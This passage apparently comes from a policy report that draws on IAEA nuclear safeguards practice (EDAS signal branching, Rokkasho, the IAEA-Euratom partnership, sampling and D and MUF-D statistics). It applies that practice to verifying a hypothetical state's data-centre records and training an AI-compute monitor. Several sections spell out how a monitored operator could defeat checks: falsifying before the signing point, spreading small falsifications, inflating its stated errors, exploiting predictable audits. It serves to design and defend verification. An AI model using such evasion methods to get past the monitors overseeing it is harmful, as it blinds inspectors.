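Under the IAEA's rules, the partner should not see the inspectors' measurements until the operator has made its declaration. This is to stop the operator from exploiting measurement error. Suppose a canister holds 10.00 kg of plutonium and the inspectors' instrument, because of ordinary error, reads 9.95 kg. If the operator sees that reading first, it can declare 9.95 kg, so the two figures agree and 50 grams of plutonium go unrecorded. An operator that has to declare first does not know whether the instrument will read high or low. It could still declare 9.95 kg for every such canister, but over 100 canisters the inspectors' readings would average about 50 grams more than the declarations, and inspectors could notice this if their instrument were accurate enough.

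The delay burdens the operator, who may want the instrument's data immediately to run the plant. Tolk and colleagues advise that joint use may be unsuitable if waiting causes serious problems. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator's accounting system must be fast, so that declarations do not hold up everyone else.

The same order matters for the labels used to train a monitor. In the example of State A, a sealed meter might record a day of power use that could pass for either training a model or serving users. Operators who saw the curve first could choose whichever label attracted less attention. If they had to declare the type of work before seeing the reading, a false label might not match it. The agreement would also have to keep the monitor's scores from them until they had declared, because a score reveals almost as much as the reading.

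Sharing live data also lets the host see when an instrument has failed. Tolk and Zendel consider this especially serious for electronic seals, since the host could open the container while the seal isn't working.

### Copying the operator's signal

Inspectors can also leave the operator's instrument alone and take a signed copy of its output, a method called signal branching. Sandia National Laboratories developed a device for it, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), with the European Commission.

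The device is a small box in the cable between the operator's sensor and computer. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, describe its parts. An electrical isolator lets signals pass from the operator's line into the box but not back. If the electronics fail, thermal fuses cut the box off from the line, so the operator's signal continues undisturbed. Inside, a computer the size of a credit card adds the time and an identification number to each packet of data, signs and encrypts the packet, and sends it to the inspectors' computer.

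Inspectors need the copy to be accurate, complete, authentic and confidential. Operators need a guarantee that the box will never delay or alter their data, and that no inspector can use it to control their equipment. They also insist on being able to physically bypass the box at any time. The box sends a regular signal to show that it is working and can detect a disconnected cable, so inspectors should be able to see a bypass as a gap in the data. But they would still have to decide whether the operator had a good reason for it.

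These demands sometimes conflict. In serial communication, a simple way of sending data along a cable, the clocks of the two devices drift apart and the receiver occasionally misreads a bit. A device that took part in the exchange could request the data again, but EDAS is only allowed to listen. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues note in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that an error in the last digit of a precise weight would hardly matter, but one that turned a P into a Q in a barcode could identify the wrong cylinder. They never managed to produce such an error in several months of testing.

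#### The trial at Springfields

The system had its field trial in 2015 at Springfields, a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant in the north of England. Cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the plant's starting material, pass through a portal where staff scan each cylinder's barcode and weigh it. The team put one EDAS box on the barcode scanner's data line and another on the scale's.

Thomas, Hymel and colleagues (2017) report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighings over nine months. Every copied item matched the operator's own records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

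Inspectors can learn more from the two streams combined than from either one alone. If a barcode appears with a weight of 2,900 kg and reappears six weeks later with 700 kg (invented figures), about 2,200 kg of material probably stayed in the plant. Repeating this calculation for many cylinders gives a fair estimate of how much uranium the plant processes and which cylinders are inside. Operators may consider that information sensitive, even if they would willingly share any single weighing.

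The trial tested whether the boxes copied the signal faithfully, but it could not test whether the scale's readings were accurate, because the team checked the copies against the operator's records of the same signal. The scale sends its readings continuously to a weighing terminal, which passes one on only when the plant's system asks for it. With the operator's agreement, the team placed the box after that terminal. An operator could therefore have changed the weight before EDAS signed it by altering the terminal's settings, and a cylinder that the system never asked the terminal to weigh would have left no copy. In the source classes described earlier, these were signed host instruments with some room for the host to act before the signing point.

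Inspectors must also learn from the operator what the data mean. A copied message may read "on" when the operator's staff understand it as "off", and even a perfect signature would not reveal the difference. Anyone training a monitor on branched data would need to confirm these meanings separately, as well as the labels.

The developers presented EDAS as a complement to inspectors' instruments, not a substitute for them. According to Thomas, it adds context, helps to explain anomalies and provides a backup when other equipment fails. In December 2016 he still listed a tamper-indicating enclosure among the features to add for a commercial version. The Springfields results therefore provide little evidence of how the device would withstand a state that was trying to defeat it.

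### Rokkasho

The largest test of shared instruments took place at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. When the IAEA and Japan began discussing safeguards there in the late 1980s, the IAEA had never designed a system for a commercial plant of this size. A forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing) met from 1988 to 1992 to advise on designing one. It included more than 50 experts from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA.

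The forum preferred independent instruments in principle, but accepted sharing with proper authentication because limited money and space would make it desirable and sometimes unavoidable. According to Ehinger and Johnson, in practice this became advice to use joint systems, preferably the operator's own. They describe what followed as difficult and expensive.

The plant acquired more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Most originally had few or no authentication features. Adding them later raised the total cost significantly, and Ehinger and Johnson believe early consultation and proper vulnerability tests would have prevented the increase.

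In one case, inspectors had planned to share the operator's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but authenticating it was too expensive to justify. Instead they measure a random selection of drums with a gamma-ray system based on the IAEA's standard equipment, which they share with the Japanese authority and not with the operator.

#### What inspectors kept for themselves

Inspectors use separate, authenticated pressure instruments on the 12 most important tanks, which measure the volume of liquid to within 0.05%. For another 80 tanks, they rely on signals split from the operator's own sensors. Their software compares the volume leaving one tank with the volume arriving in the next, so to go unnoticed, a false reading from one sensor would have to agree with the readings from neighbouring tanks.

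Converting a pressure gauge's reading to a volume requires a calibration equation, which staff establish by adding known amounts of liquid to the empty tank and recording the pressure each time. As described earlier, inspectors checked the calibration of the most important tanks most closely and relied on the operator's data for the least important. That division was hard to reverse because the calibration equipment often stood inside cells that would close once the plant handled radioactive material. Later checks must send liquid from accessible corridors through pipes that the first calibrations may not have used. Ehinger and Johnson recommend permanent calibration equipment, which would let inspectors repeat the original procedure under the same conditions.

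Inspectors also share the operator's sampling system. It draws liquid from the tanks into small vials, which travel through pneumatic tubes at 20 metres per second. The IAEA and Japan added their own loading machine for empty vials and installed detectors at strategic points along the tubes. The detectors record how long each vial takes between the machine, the sampling point and the inspectors' laboratory, so a vial diverted on the way should arrive late. However, the system can sample only a few tanks at once and has to be scheduled well in advance, which makes it difficult for inspectors to take random samples at short notice.

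#### Two opposite conclusions

In December 2009, Ehinger and Johnson recommended that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent measuring and monitoring systems wherever possible. They suggested that equipment owned and controlled by the IAEA might have cost less because it would have needed less authentication. They conceded that a plant's physical limits will always force the parties to share some systems.

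The operator saw the matter differently. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a paper from the plant's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, and the engineering company Orano, presents signal splitting as something the operator adopted after studying how to use its own equipment for inspections. Building inspection needs into the design was partly meant to reduce the cost of installing and maintaining systems.

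The two sides may disagree partly because they count different parties' costs. Splitting a signal saves the operator from making room for a second instrument, but inspectors have to pay for proof that the split signal is genuine. We also can't tell from Rokkasho how expensive sharing would have been with authentication in the first design, because authentication there came late.

A smaller Japanese plant that makes plutonium fuel is a partial comparison. The operator and the inspectorates worked together on the safeguards equipment from the early design stage. *A Consideration to Safeguards Equipments from Operator's View Point* reports that the instruments fitted the automated process without losing reliability or effectiveness. This is an operator's account of its own success, but it is consistent with Ehinger and Johnson's view that starting early is valuable.

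#### Inspectors' samples in the operator's laboratory

At Rokkasho, sharing could extend to chemical analysis, since the plan is to use the operator's laboratory if the inspectors' on-site laboratory is unavailable. This creates problems that a shared sensor does not. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, written by staff of the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, acknowledges that the company designed its laboratory for process control and accounting, not for safeguards. The paper lists authentication of the samples and of the analytical procedures among the difficulties.

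Inspectors could build on the reviews of the laboratory's methods that the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the company have carried out together since 2012. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes checks of documents, demonstrations on site and comparisons with other laboratories. Such reviews can establish that the staff are able to measure plutonium accurately, but not that they did so with a particular inspector's sample on a particular night. To establish that, inspectors would need to watch the analysis or slip in samples whose plutonium content only they know.

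The rule that declarations come first is also harder to apply. If the operator's chemists analyse the inspectors' sample, the operator could learn the result before anyone else, so the rule would hold only if the operator declared its own figure before the analysis began.

### The dispute between the IAEA and Euratom

A partner can be another inspectorate rather than the plant operator. The IAEA shared its work with one in Western Europe, and for about twenty years the two bodies struggled to agree on how much one could rely on the other.

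Euratom inspected nuclear plants in its member states before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons existed, and those states wanted to keep that arrangement. The Soviet Union, anxious about West Germany's nuclear potential, blocked a Euratom monopoly on inspections, according to an IAEA account. In 1973 the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons agreed to combine their safeguards, which let those states ratify the treaty in 1975.

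The agreement required the two inspectorates to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication. They tried two arrangements. Under the "observation regime", Euratom inspectors did the work while IAEA inspectors watched. In "joint teams", inspectors from both bodies worked together. *Safeguards in the European Union*, published in 1995 by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, both IAEA officials at the time, describes the effort involved. The IAEA was spending 650 person-days a year on one plant that made plutonium-uranium fuel, and 450 on a plant that made ordinary uranium fuel. In 1990 it took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries, and Euratom probably took at least as many, although half the total would have been enough. Both bodies were also developing their own video surveillance systems.

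Both the IAEA and Euratom had grounds for complaint. The IAEA was spending far more effort on plants in Euratom countries than on similar plants elsewhere, and its inspectors learned less from watching a Euratom inspector read an instrument than from taking an independent measurement. Euratom had its own inspectors, laboratories and decades of experience, and the agreement between them required the IAEA to use these. Plant operators had to deal with two inspectorates whose demands could conflict.

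On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. It replaced observation and joint teams with "one job, one person", under which one inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom does a task that previously took two. The two bodies agreed to plan inspections together, use common instruments and share laboratory capacity.

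The IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions. In June 1992 Blix told its Board of Governors that arrangements "tantamount to a delegation" of the IAEA's tasks would be unacceptable. The partnership therefore added quality checks on the other inspectorate's work. At ordinary power reactors, for example, Euratom could install and remove sealed surveillance units between the yearly stocktakes. Devices on the units recorded their location, so the IAEA could confirm where they had been. Staff from both bodies then reviewed the results together in Luxembourg.

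At one German uranium fuel plant, the IAEA's inspection effort fell from 450 person-days a year to 65. Its total in the Euratom states fell from about 3,000 to about 1,200, partly because two large plants shut down. One of the plutonium-fuel plants with a large reduction was also not operating fully. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who reported these figures, helped carry out the policy. Their figures measure effort, not whether the IAEA would still have detected a diversion that Euratom had missed.

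The same question arises for a monitor trained on shared inspection work. Under "one job, one person", a Euratom inspector might confirm many of the labels used to train an IAEA model. Euratom is not the operator, but the inspected states created it. The IAEA would need to record which body confirmed each label and test a sample of Euratom's labels itself.

### When partners ask to be trusted

Strict rules annoy the people who have to work with them. Tolk and Zendel report that partners who cannot repair their own instruments or see their data promptly often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" The question is reasonable, since most operators have never tried to deceive an inspector.

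Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust the partner wants would often let it alter the equipment or the data. Anyone could then question whether the IAEA's conclusions were independent, even if the partner had changed nothing. They add that only a directive from the Director General, not inspectors in the field, can grant such trust. Without one, inspectors must treat the partner as a potential adversary.

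People also ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the IAEA's equipment. Tolk and Zendel write that without adequate authentication, the only valid answer is "I don't know". The absence of known tampering is poor evidence that none occurred if nobody could have detected it.

Tolk and colleagues argue that the rules also benefit the partner. If an unauthenticated system produces a strange reading, inspectors can't tell a fault from a deception, and an honest plant may come under suspicion. The operator then has to pay for the investigation and the disruption. A signed record gives the operator evidence to defend itself. This argument will not satisfy an operator whose production line is waiting for a repair.

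The rules also let inspectors use data from equipment they do not trust as additional information, to check whether it agrees with everything else. If a shared instrument does not meet every requirement, the partners can agree on extra measures to make up for the weakness.

### Authentication before collection

Joint use remains part of the IAEA's plans. At the J-MOX fuel plant, inspectors will rely on extensive shared systems that run unattended and transmit data remotely. The advice to consider safeguards early has also spread to other kinds of facility. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) tells designers of waste facilities that doing so can reduce costs and avoid retrofits.

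The case for authenticating early is stronger for training data than for hardware. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and its partners could still pay to authenticate instruments that were already in place. Nobody can retroactively authenticate old readings, because a signature protects a record only from the moment of signing. A model might later find some errors in these readings by comparing them with authenticated ones, but the old readings would remain host records.

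Suppose State A has 40 data centres, and the parties spend the first months of the agreement arguing over where on each meter to sign the data. Every 30 days of argument adds 1,200 site-days of unsigned readings, twice the 600 that inspectors have from their own meters. If the inspectorate then trains its monitor on all the available data, the unsigned readings will affect its baseline for normal activity for as long as they stay in the training set. The parties would do better to agree first on the signing point, the clock and the order in which operators declare and inspectors reveal, and to begin collection at fewer sites if necessary.

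The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens when protection fails. Tolk and colleagues require every safeguards system to have a plan for restoring confidence after a possible compromise. For a training set, the plan has to cover the data as well as the instrument. If inspectors find a broken seal on a meter in June and last saw it intact in March, someone could have copied the signing key at any time in between. About 90 site-days from that meter would then have to be reclassified as host records. If they were among the inspectors' 600 independent site-days, that set would shrink by about 15%.

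## Checking supplied records against the inspectors' own measurements

Seals and signatures don't make a record reliable if the host could have changed it before it was sealed or signed, and this is true of most of State A's data. Inspectors can still check such records by measuring some of the same things themselves and comparing the results. The host's records still don't count as independent data after this check, but it lets the inspectorate estimate how wrong they are as a group, which it should do before training a monitor on them.

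The method comes from nuclear accounting, and the IAEA (1982) described it in a volume of its *Safeguards Technical Manual*. According to a conference paper from the same period, *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)*, the operators' figures go into the material balance if they don't differ significantly from the inspectors'. The reliability of the balance therefore depends heavily on what discrepancies the statistical tests can detect.

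### Drawing the sample

Inspectors first sort the declared items into strata, groups of similar items that they can measure in the same way. One stratum might be drums of uranium powder and another finished fuel rods. For State A, a stratum could be the site-days from data centres of similar size, with the same declared type of work and the same model of meter.

*Statistics applied to safeguards* explains that measuring every item would be expensive, slow and disruptive to the plant, so inspectors draw a random sample from each stratum. Operators must not be able to predict which items will be chosen. When planning inspections, the IAEA assumes that any false record is a deliberate attempt to hide a diversion, although it accepts that many are innocent mistakes. An inspection that can detect careful falsification will also detect most clerical errors.

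Inspectors then measure each sampled item and subtract their value from the host's to get a paired difference. If both sides measured well, the difference should be close to zero whether the item holds 5 kg or 20 kg, because the true content cancels out. The host's records are useful even to inspectors who distrust them, because without a figure for each item, inspectors would have to estimate the total from their sample alone, and the variation between items would add to the error.

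### Testing records one at a time

The simplest test is to check each paired difference separately. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual rule. Inspectors divide the difference by the operator's value and raise an alarm if the result is more than three times its standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the error. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about one in 700 honestly declared items exceeds that limit.

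The IAEA has traditionally used zero-defect sampling, in which a sample passes only if inspectors find no false items in it. This makes it easy to work out how many items to check. If inspectors check n of N records at random, a given false record escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N. If there are r false records, they all escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Inspectors set this equal to β, the chance they will accept of missing every false record, and solve for n:

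n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

Suppose 200 of State A's 20,000 site-day records are false, and that inspectors can check any record they draw. If they accept a 5% chance of missing all 200, they need 298 checks, about 1.5% of the records. But if only 20 records are false, the same 298 checks have about a 26% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 2,783 checks.

The formula therefore depends on a guess about r, and nuclear inspectors have a good basis for that guess. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", meaning it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that much. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 360 containers of plutonium-uranium powder, holding an average of 0.375 kg of plutonium each. Someone who wants to divert 8 kg has to empty about 21 of them, and inspectors need to check 48 to have a 95% chance of finding at least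 one that was emptied. Training data have no such minimum, since a model might learn something false from far fewer than 200 altered examples.

A diverter can also take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. In another example, the manual describes a plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, where inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. The first two sample sizes in the table come from the manual, and the last row applies the same totals to a diversion spread as thinly as possible across the containers.

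| How the operator takes 1,500 kg | What inspectors use | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| Empties 75 containers | A quick check, such as tipping the container or using a gamma detector | 470 |
| Takes 4 kg from each of 375 containers | An accurate measurement of each sampled container | 96 |
| Takes 125 g from each of the 12,000 containers | Accurate measurements, averaged over the sample | Depends on the measurement errors |

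The second sample is smaller because there are more false records to find, but each check costs more. A diverter gains nothing by spreading the loss over several strata. Suppose each stratum's sample has a 5% chance of missing a loss of the full 1,500 kg. If the diverter takes half from each of two strata, each sample has about a 22% chance of missing its half, but the chance that both miss is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. The IAEA tried three ways of splitting the loss among seven strata, and the chance that every sample missed was between 4.3% and 4.9%.

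The loss in the last row of the table is much harder to detect. Losing 125 g from a 20 kg container is a loss of about 0.6%. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure radiation from outside a container have an uncertainty of 1–10%, while chemical analysis of a sample typically achieves 0.1–1%. An inspector who opened one container and analysed it well might see nothing unusual in it, or in the next one.

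### Adding up small differences

The D statistic is the IAEA's tool for finding small shifts in one direction. For a single stratum,

D = N × (average paired difference),

where N is the number of items in the stratum. D estimates how much the host has overstated or understated the whole stratum. Strictly speaking, it measures only the disagreement between the two sides. Inspectors can attribute the disagreement to the host only if their own measurements have no bias of their own.

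Suppose State A declares its power use for a stratum of 400 site-days, and inspectors take their own meter readings on 40 of them, chosen at random. On those 40, the operators' figures average 6 MWh a day higher than the inspectors'. The state might be overstating power use to hide that it has moved some machines to an undeclared site, but an honest calibration error could produce the same difference.

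The paired differences have a random error of 15 MWh, which varies from day to day, and a systematic error of 2 MWh, which stays the same throughout the period. Both figures are standard deviations, and both combine the host's errors with the inspectors'. For one day, the combined error is √(15² + 2²), or about 15 MWh, so the item test raises an alarm at about 45 MWh. A shift of 6 MWh seldom reaches that. If the operators added 6 MWh to every day, the 40 tests would raise at least one alarm about 17% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest host. (This treats the days as independent.)

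D uses the same 40 readings better. Here D = 400 × 6 = 2,400 MWh, and its standard deviation, from the formula that Burr and colleagues give, is

σ_D = N√(σ_R²/n + σ_S²) = 400 × √(225/40 + 4) ≈ 1,240 MWh,

where σ_R is the random error, σ_S the systematic error and n the number of days compared. D is therefore 1.93 standard deviations above zero.

Whether this counts as an alarm depends on the test, which inspectors should choose before they see the data so that they can't pick one to get the conclusion they want. A one-sided test, which looks only for overstatement, has a 5% false-alarm rate if its threshold is 1.65 standard deviations, and it flags State A. A test with the same false-alarm rate that looks for shifts in both directions has a threshold of 1.96, which State A falls just short of. A three-sigma test, with a threshold of three standard deviations, doesn't flag State A either.

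Stewart and Schneider's *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation* treats a statistical discrepancy as a signal to investigate its causes, and leaves the search for evidence of diversion to that investigation. That seems right for State A, since an honest host would produce a D this high about 2.7% of the time. Statistical calculations also protect both the host and the inspectorate because, according to Lovett's *Practical Problems in the Use of Statistical Techniques in Safeguards* (1974), they make the system impersonal and reduce the risk that someone alleges diversion on questionable evidence.

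Comparing more days would help only a little, because it reduces the random error but not the systematic error. With all 400 days, the random error would almost average out, but the systematic error would stay at 2 MWh a day, or 800 MWh in total. The standard deviation of D would fall only to about 850 MWh, and the same 6 MWh shift would be 2.8 standard deviations above zero, still below three sigma. The IAEA's manual gives a similar example, in which a shipper and a receiver both measured all 22 cylinders in a delivery of uranium. Their totals for uranium-235 differed by 3.48 pounds out of about 2,100, which was unremarkable because the standard deviation was 3.82 pounds. More than half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) came from systematic errors that affected every cylinder.

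#### Using both tests together

The item test and D are good at finding different kinds of cheating. Burr and colleagues simulated a stratum of 200 items in which an operator falsified 20, 30 or 40. They split a fixed total evenly among the falsified items, so each false record was closer to the truth when more items were falsified. The item tests detected the falsification 17% of the time with 20 false items and only 6% with 40. D's detection rate also started at 17% but fell only to 14%. All these rates are low because the simulated measurements had large random errors, 10% on each side.

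The IAEA's sampling plans rely on the item tests alone, although D is better at detecting "bias defects", meaning small falsifications spread over many items, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-byitem tests* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023). Krieger, of the Jülich research centre in Germany, and four IAEA co-authors therefore analyse plans that apply both tests, to see whether inspectors could take smaller samples and still reach the required probability of detection.

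Inspectors could plausibly take smaller samples if they also tested D, because D needs no extra measurements. But the second test would add false alarms. In State A's stratum, the 40 item tests as a group would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, and so would the 5% test on D, for a combined rate of up to about 10%. To get back to 5%, inspectors would have to raise both thresholds, which would lose some of the gain. Smaller samples would also reduce detection most when the host has falsified only a few records by a large amount, which is where item tests work best.

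### Where a loss can hide

A host that has removed material can record the remaining stock truthfully and hope that inspectors attribute the gap to measurement error. MUF then rises and D does not. It can instead falsify the records so that the books balance, in which case MUF stays at zero and D changes. It can also combine the two.

The IAEA's manual illustrates this check with a plant that starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500, ships 800 and should have 700 left. The operator removes 100 units, so only 600 remain. The example leaves out measurement error and assumes that inspectors check everything.

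| What the operator writes in the books | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true final stock of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false final stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments 20 too high and final stock 30 too high | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Opening stock 100 too low, final stock true | 0 | −100 | 100 |

For a whole plant, D is the sum of the differences for opening stock and receipts minus those for shipments and final stock, which is why it is negative here. MUF − D equals the missing 100 units in every row. The IAEA describes MUF − D as the inspector's estimate of MUF, since it corrects the operator's balance for the errors that inspectors found.

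With real measurements, MUF − D can be more precise than D. At a uranium fuel plant described in the manual, the standard deviation was 212 kg for MUF, 293 kg for D and 202 kg for MUF − D. This is possible because MUF and D share the operator's systematic errors, which cancel when inspectors subtract one from the other.

Inspectors could test D and then MUF, or run a single test on MUF − D. In its manual, the IAEA prefers the single test because it has a higher probability of detection. A host that hides part of a loss in false records and the rest in measurement error may keep each part below its own threshold, but MUF − D adds the parts together.

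Goldman and Beedgen (1982), in *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion*, compared the pair of tests with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the figures fit an honest plant with how well they fit the most likely combination of loss and falsification. In one example, a host removes 2 kg and hides 1 kg of it with false records, and the operator's and inspectors' MUFs each have a standard deviation of 1 kg. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the pair of tests detected this 22% of the time and the likelihood-ratio test 61%. In another, the operator's MUF was 1 kg and the inspectors' was 3 kg, and the plant passed the pair of tests but failed the likelihood-ratio test. Goldman and Beedgen assumed that inspectors know the size of the measurement errors, which is often the hardest part.

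A host can also spread a falsification over time. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, develops methods for testing a sequence of MUF − D figures from a plutonium-uranium fuel plant. If a host hides a loss of half a standard deviation every month, no single month looks suspicious. After a year the hidden loss totals six monthly standard deviations, while independent errors would have grown only by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The ratio of 1.7 is just enough to be significant in a one-sided 5% test. Systematic errors that persist from month to month would weaken the test, because they grow as fast as the loss does.

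### Why false records upset the calculation

The usual calculations assume that D follows a normal distribution and has the same spread whether or not the host cheats. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, also from Los Alamos, points out that either assumption can be false. If the host falsifies only some items, D depends on how many of them happen to fall in the sample. This increases D's standard deviation and can make its distribution far from normal. Estimates that ignore this effect can be far too optimistic.

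State A's stratum shows how large the error can be. Suppose the operators overstate the total by 4,800 MWh. If they add 12 MWh to each of the 400 days, D behaves as expected, and the one-sided 5% test detects the falsification about 99% of the time. If they instead add 300 MWh to each of 16 days, there is an 18% chance that none of those days is among the 40 that inspectors compare, in which case D is centred on zero, as if the host were honest. D is centred on 3,000 MWh if the sample includes one of the 16 days, and on 6,000 MWh if it includes two. Averaged over the possible samples, the probability of detection is about 76%.

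The IAEA's manual makes some allowance for this. For planning, it commonly assumes that falsification quadruples the random part of D's variance. It calls this a reasonable upper bound, corresponding to falsifying an item by about 3.5 times its random error. In the example, that is about 52 MWh a day, so 300 MWh is well outside the range. With the allowance, the estimate falls only from 99% to 91%.

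The item test fills most of this gap. A false reading that is 300 MWh too high stands out if it is sampled, so the test catches the operators whenever the sample includes at least one of the 16 falsified days, which happens 82% of the time. The worst case for inspectors is probably in the middle, with each falsification just small enough to pass the item test. An inspectorate can simulate many patterns of falsification and plan for the one it detects least often.

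### Estimating the errors

All of these tests depend on knowing the measurement errors, such as State A's 15 MWh and 2 MWh. Inspectors can estimate these errors by starting from the instrument and adding up the known sources of error, or by comparing repeated results from the field. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, report that the first approach often gives a smaller error than the second, a gap known as "dark uncertainty". Inspectors often use detectors in plants where conditions vary and the items differ from those used for calibration. One method of measuring uranium enrichment can have a random error below 0.5% under good conditions, but results from drums of uranium oxide suggest a larger error.

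The paired differences are a good source of field results, but they mix the host's errors with the inspectors'. A method named after the statistician Frank Grubbs separates the two without either side having to measure an item twice. Both sides' readings follow the true values, so the variation they share must come from real differences between items. The remaining variation in each set is that side's own random error.

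Suppose the inspectors' 40 daily readings have a variance of 2,644, the operators' readings for the same days have a variance of 2,581, and the covariance, which measures how far the two sets rise and fall together, is 2,500. Subtracting the covariance from each variance leaves 144 for the inspectors and 81 for the operators. The square roots of these give random errors of 12 and 9 MWh. The two remainders add up to 225, and its square root is the 15 MWh in the example.

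The separate figures are much less certain than their sum. With the formula Bonner and colleagues quote, the inspectors' 144 has a standard deviation of about 126, because real power use varies far more than the errors do. The combined 225 has a standard deviation of only about 51. Burr and colleagues therefore also estimate the combined errors directly from the differences, which is all that D requires. Inspectors would get a better estimate of their own error by testing their meter against a load of known size.

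Systematic error is harder to estimate because it shows up only as a change from one inspection period to the next. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues, the operator's systematic error was still uncertain by about 50% after five periods with ten pairs each. That much uncertainty could change the test result for State A. If the systematic error were 1 MWh instead of 2, D would be 2.3 standard deviations above zero. If it were 3 MWh, D would be only 1.6 above, and the host would pass the 5% test.

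Burr and colleagues studied how poor estimates affect inspection planning. In one simulated case, the correct sample size was 22. When inspectors estimated the errors from two earlier periods with two pairs each, their planned sample size was typically off by about 13. With 500 earlier pairs, it was still typically off by about 6. Burr and colleagues conclude that two periods of two pairs are too few, and they consider three to five periods of ten pairs usually feasible.

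#### Errors stated by the host

The host also states its own measurement errors, and it has a reason to exaggerate them. The plant in the earlier example had 500 kg of plutonium on its books and a MUF of 1.5 kg. If the standard deviation of MUF is really 0.5 kg, that is three standard deviations and a clear alarm. If the operator persuades inspectors that it is 1 kg, the same MUF is only 1.5 standard deviations and does not trigger an alarm in a 5% test. The IAEA's manual lists misstated errors, hidden stocks and badly recorded data among the things that distort the evaluation of MUF. An operator that understates its errors risks false alarms instead.

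Inspectors can check the host's claim against the paired differences, but Grubbs's method assumes that nobody has falsified the data. A host that planned ahead could weaken the test by making its own readings noisier, without falsifying the total. If State A's operators raised their random error from 9 to 30 MWh, the 5% threshold for D would rise from about 2,040 to 3,610 MWh, and the 2,400 MWh discrepancy would no longer raise an alarm.

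This resembles the earlier case in which mislabelled days raised a monitor's alarm threshold. The parties could negotiate a maximum error for the host's meters and treat a persistent excess as a fault that the host has to repair. If the measured error exceeded the maximum, inspectors would use the maximum instead, although an honest host with a bad meter would face more alarms until it fixed the meter.

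### Yesterday's power reading

Nuclear inspectors can reweigh a drum of uranium days after the operator weighed it, if the drum is in their sample. State A's inspectors cannot remeasure past power use, so they can check the operators' reading for a given day against their own measurement only if the inspectorate had its own instrument running at the site that day.

Nuclear plants have a similar problem with moving material, so the IAEA's inspection plans have to cover what enters and leaves a plant as well as the stock inside it. The assurance from the manual's statistics is also limited. In its scenarios, data falsification counts only if inspectors could have verified the material concerned, and "Material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded."

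Inspectors can audit an archive of power data only where independent meters already ran, on days that the host could not predict. Suppose State A's 20,000 records include the operators' own readings for all 600 site-days that the inspectors' sealed meters covered. If the operators had no idea which days those were, the 600 comparisons would have a 99.8% chance of catching at least one of 200 false readings, and a 46% chance of catching at least one of 20. If the operators knew all 600 days, they would report those days accurately and falsify others, and the audit would find nothing. If they knew 500 of them, only the other 100 comparisons could catch a false reading, and the chance of catching at least one of 200 would fall to 64%.

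If the host can predict which days inspectors will audit, good results on those days would be misleading. Paired differences close to zero would show that the operators' meters work. The inspectorate could infer from them that the rest of the archive is accurate only if the audited days were chosen at random and the host could not predict them.

Records from before the first sealed meter was installed are the hardest to check. If 10,000 of the 20,000 site-days predate the agreement, later comparisons cannot test them directly. The electricity supplier's bills could confirm the total for a month, but operators could still move power use from one day to another in their records without changing that total.

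The parties could improve future archives by changing how they install the meters. For example, each of State A's 40 data centres could have a sealed meter that records continuously but keeps its readings locked. After the operators had declared a month's figures, the inspectorate would pick 10% of the site-days at random, and the meters would release only those readings. The operators would not know which days would be checked when they made their declarations. Over a year this would give 1,460 comparisons, with an 88% chance of including at least one of 20 false days. State A would keep the other 90% of the readings private, though it would need some proof that the meters released nothing more.

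## Deciding how much weight supplied data get in training

Once an audit has shown roughly how wrong the host's records could be, the inspectorate has to decide how much to let those records influence its monitor. If it leaves them out, the monitor learns only from the few examples that inspectors collected. If it weights every record equally, the monitor mostly learns what the operators wrote down, because State A's 20,000 site-days outnumber the inspectors' 600 by 33 to 1. Statisticians have a formula for choosing a weight between these extremes when estimating a single number, and part of it also applies to training.

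### Combining two estimates

Suppose the monitor needs to know the average daily power use of data centres that serve users. Daily use has a standard deviation of 50 MWh, as in the audit example. Inspectors have reliable readings for about 150 days, so their average has a standard error (its typical error from using only a sample) of 50/√150, or about 4 MWh. The operators supply readings for 2,500 days, so their average has a standard error of 1 MWh. But the operators' average may also be off by a fixed amount, the bias b, which more days of the same data would not reduce.

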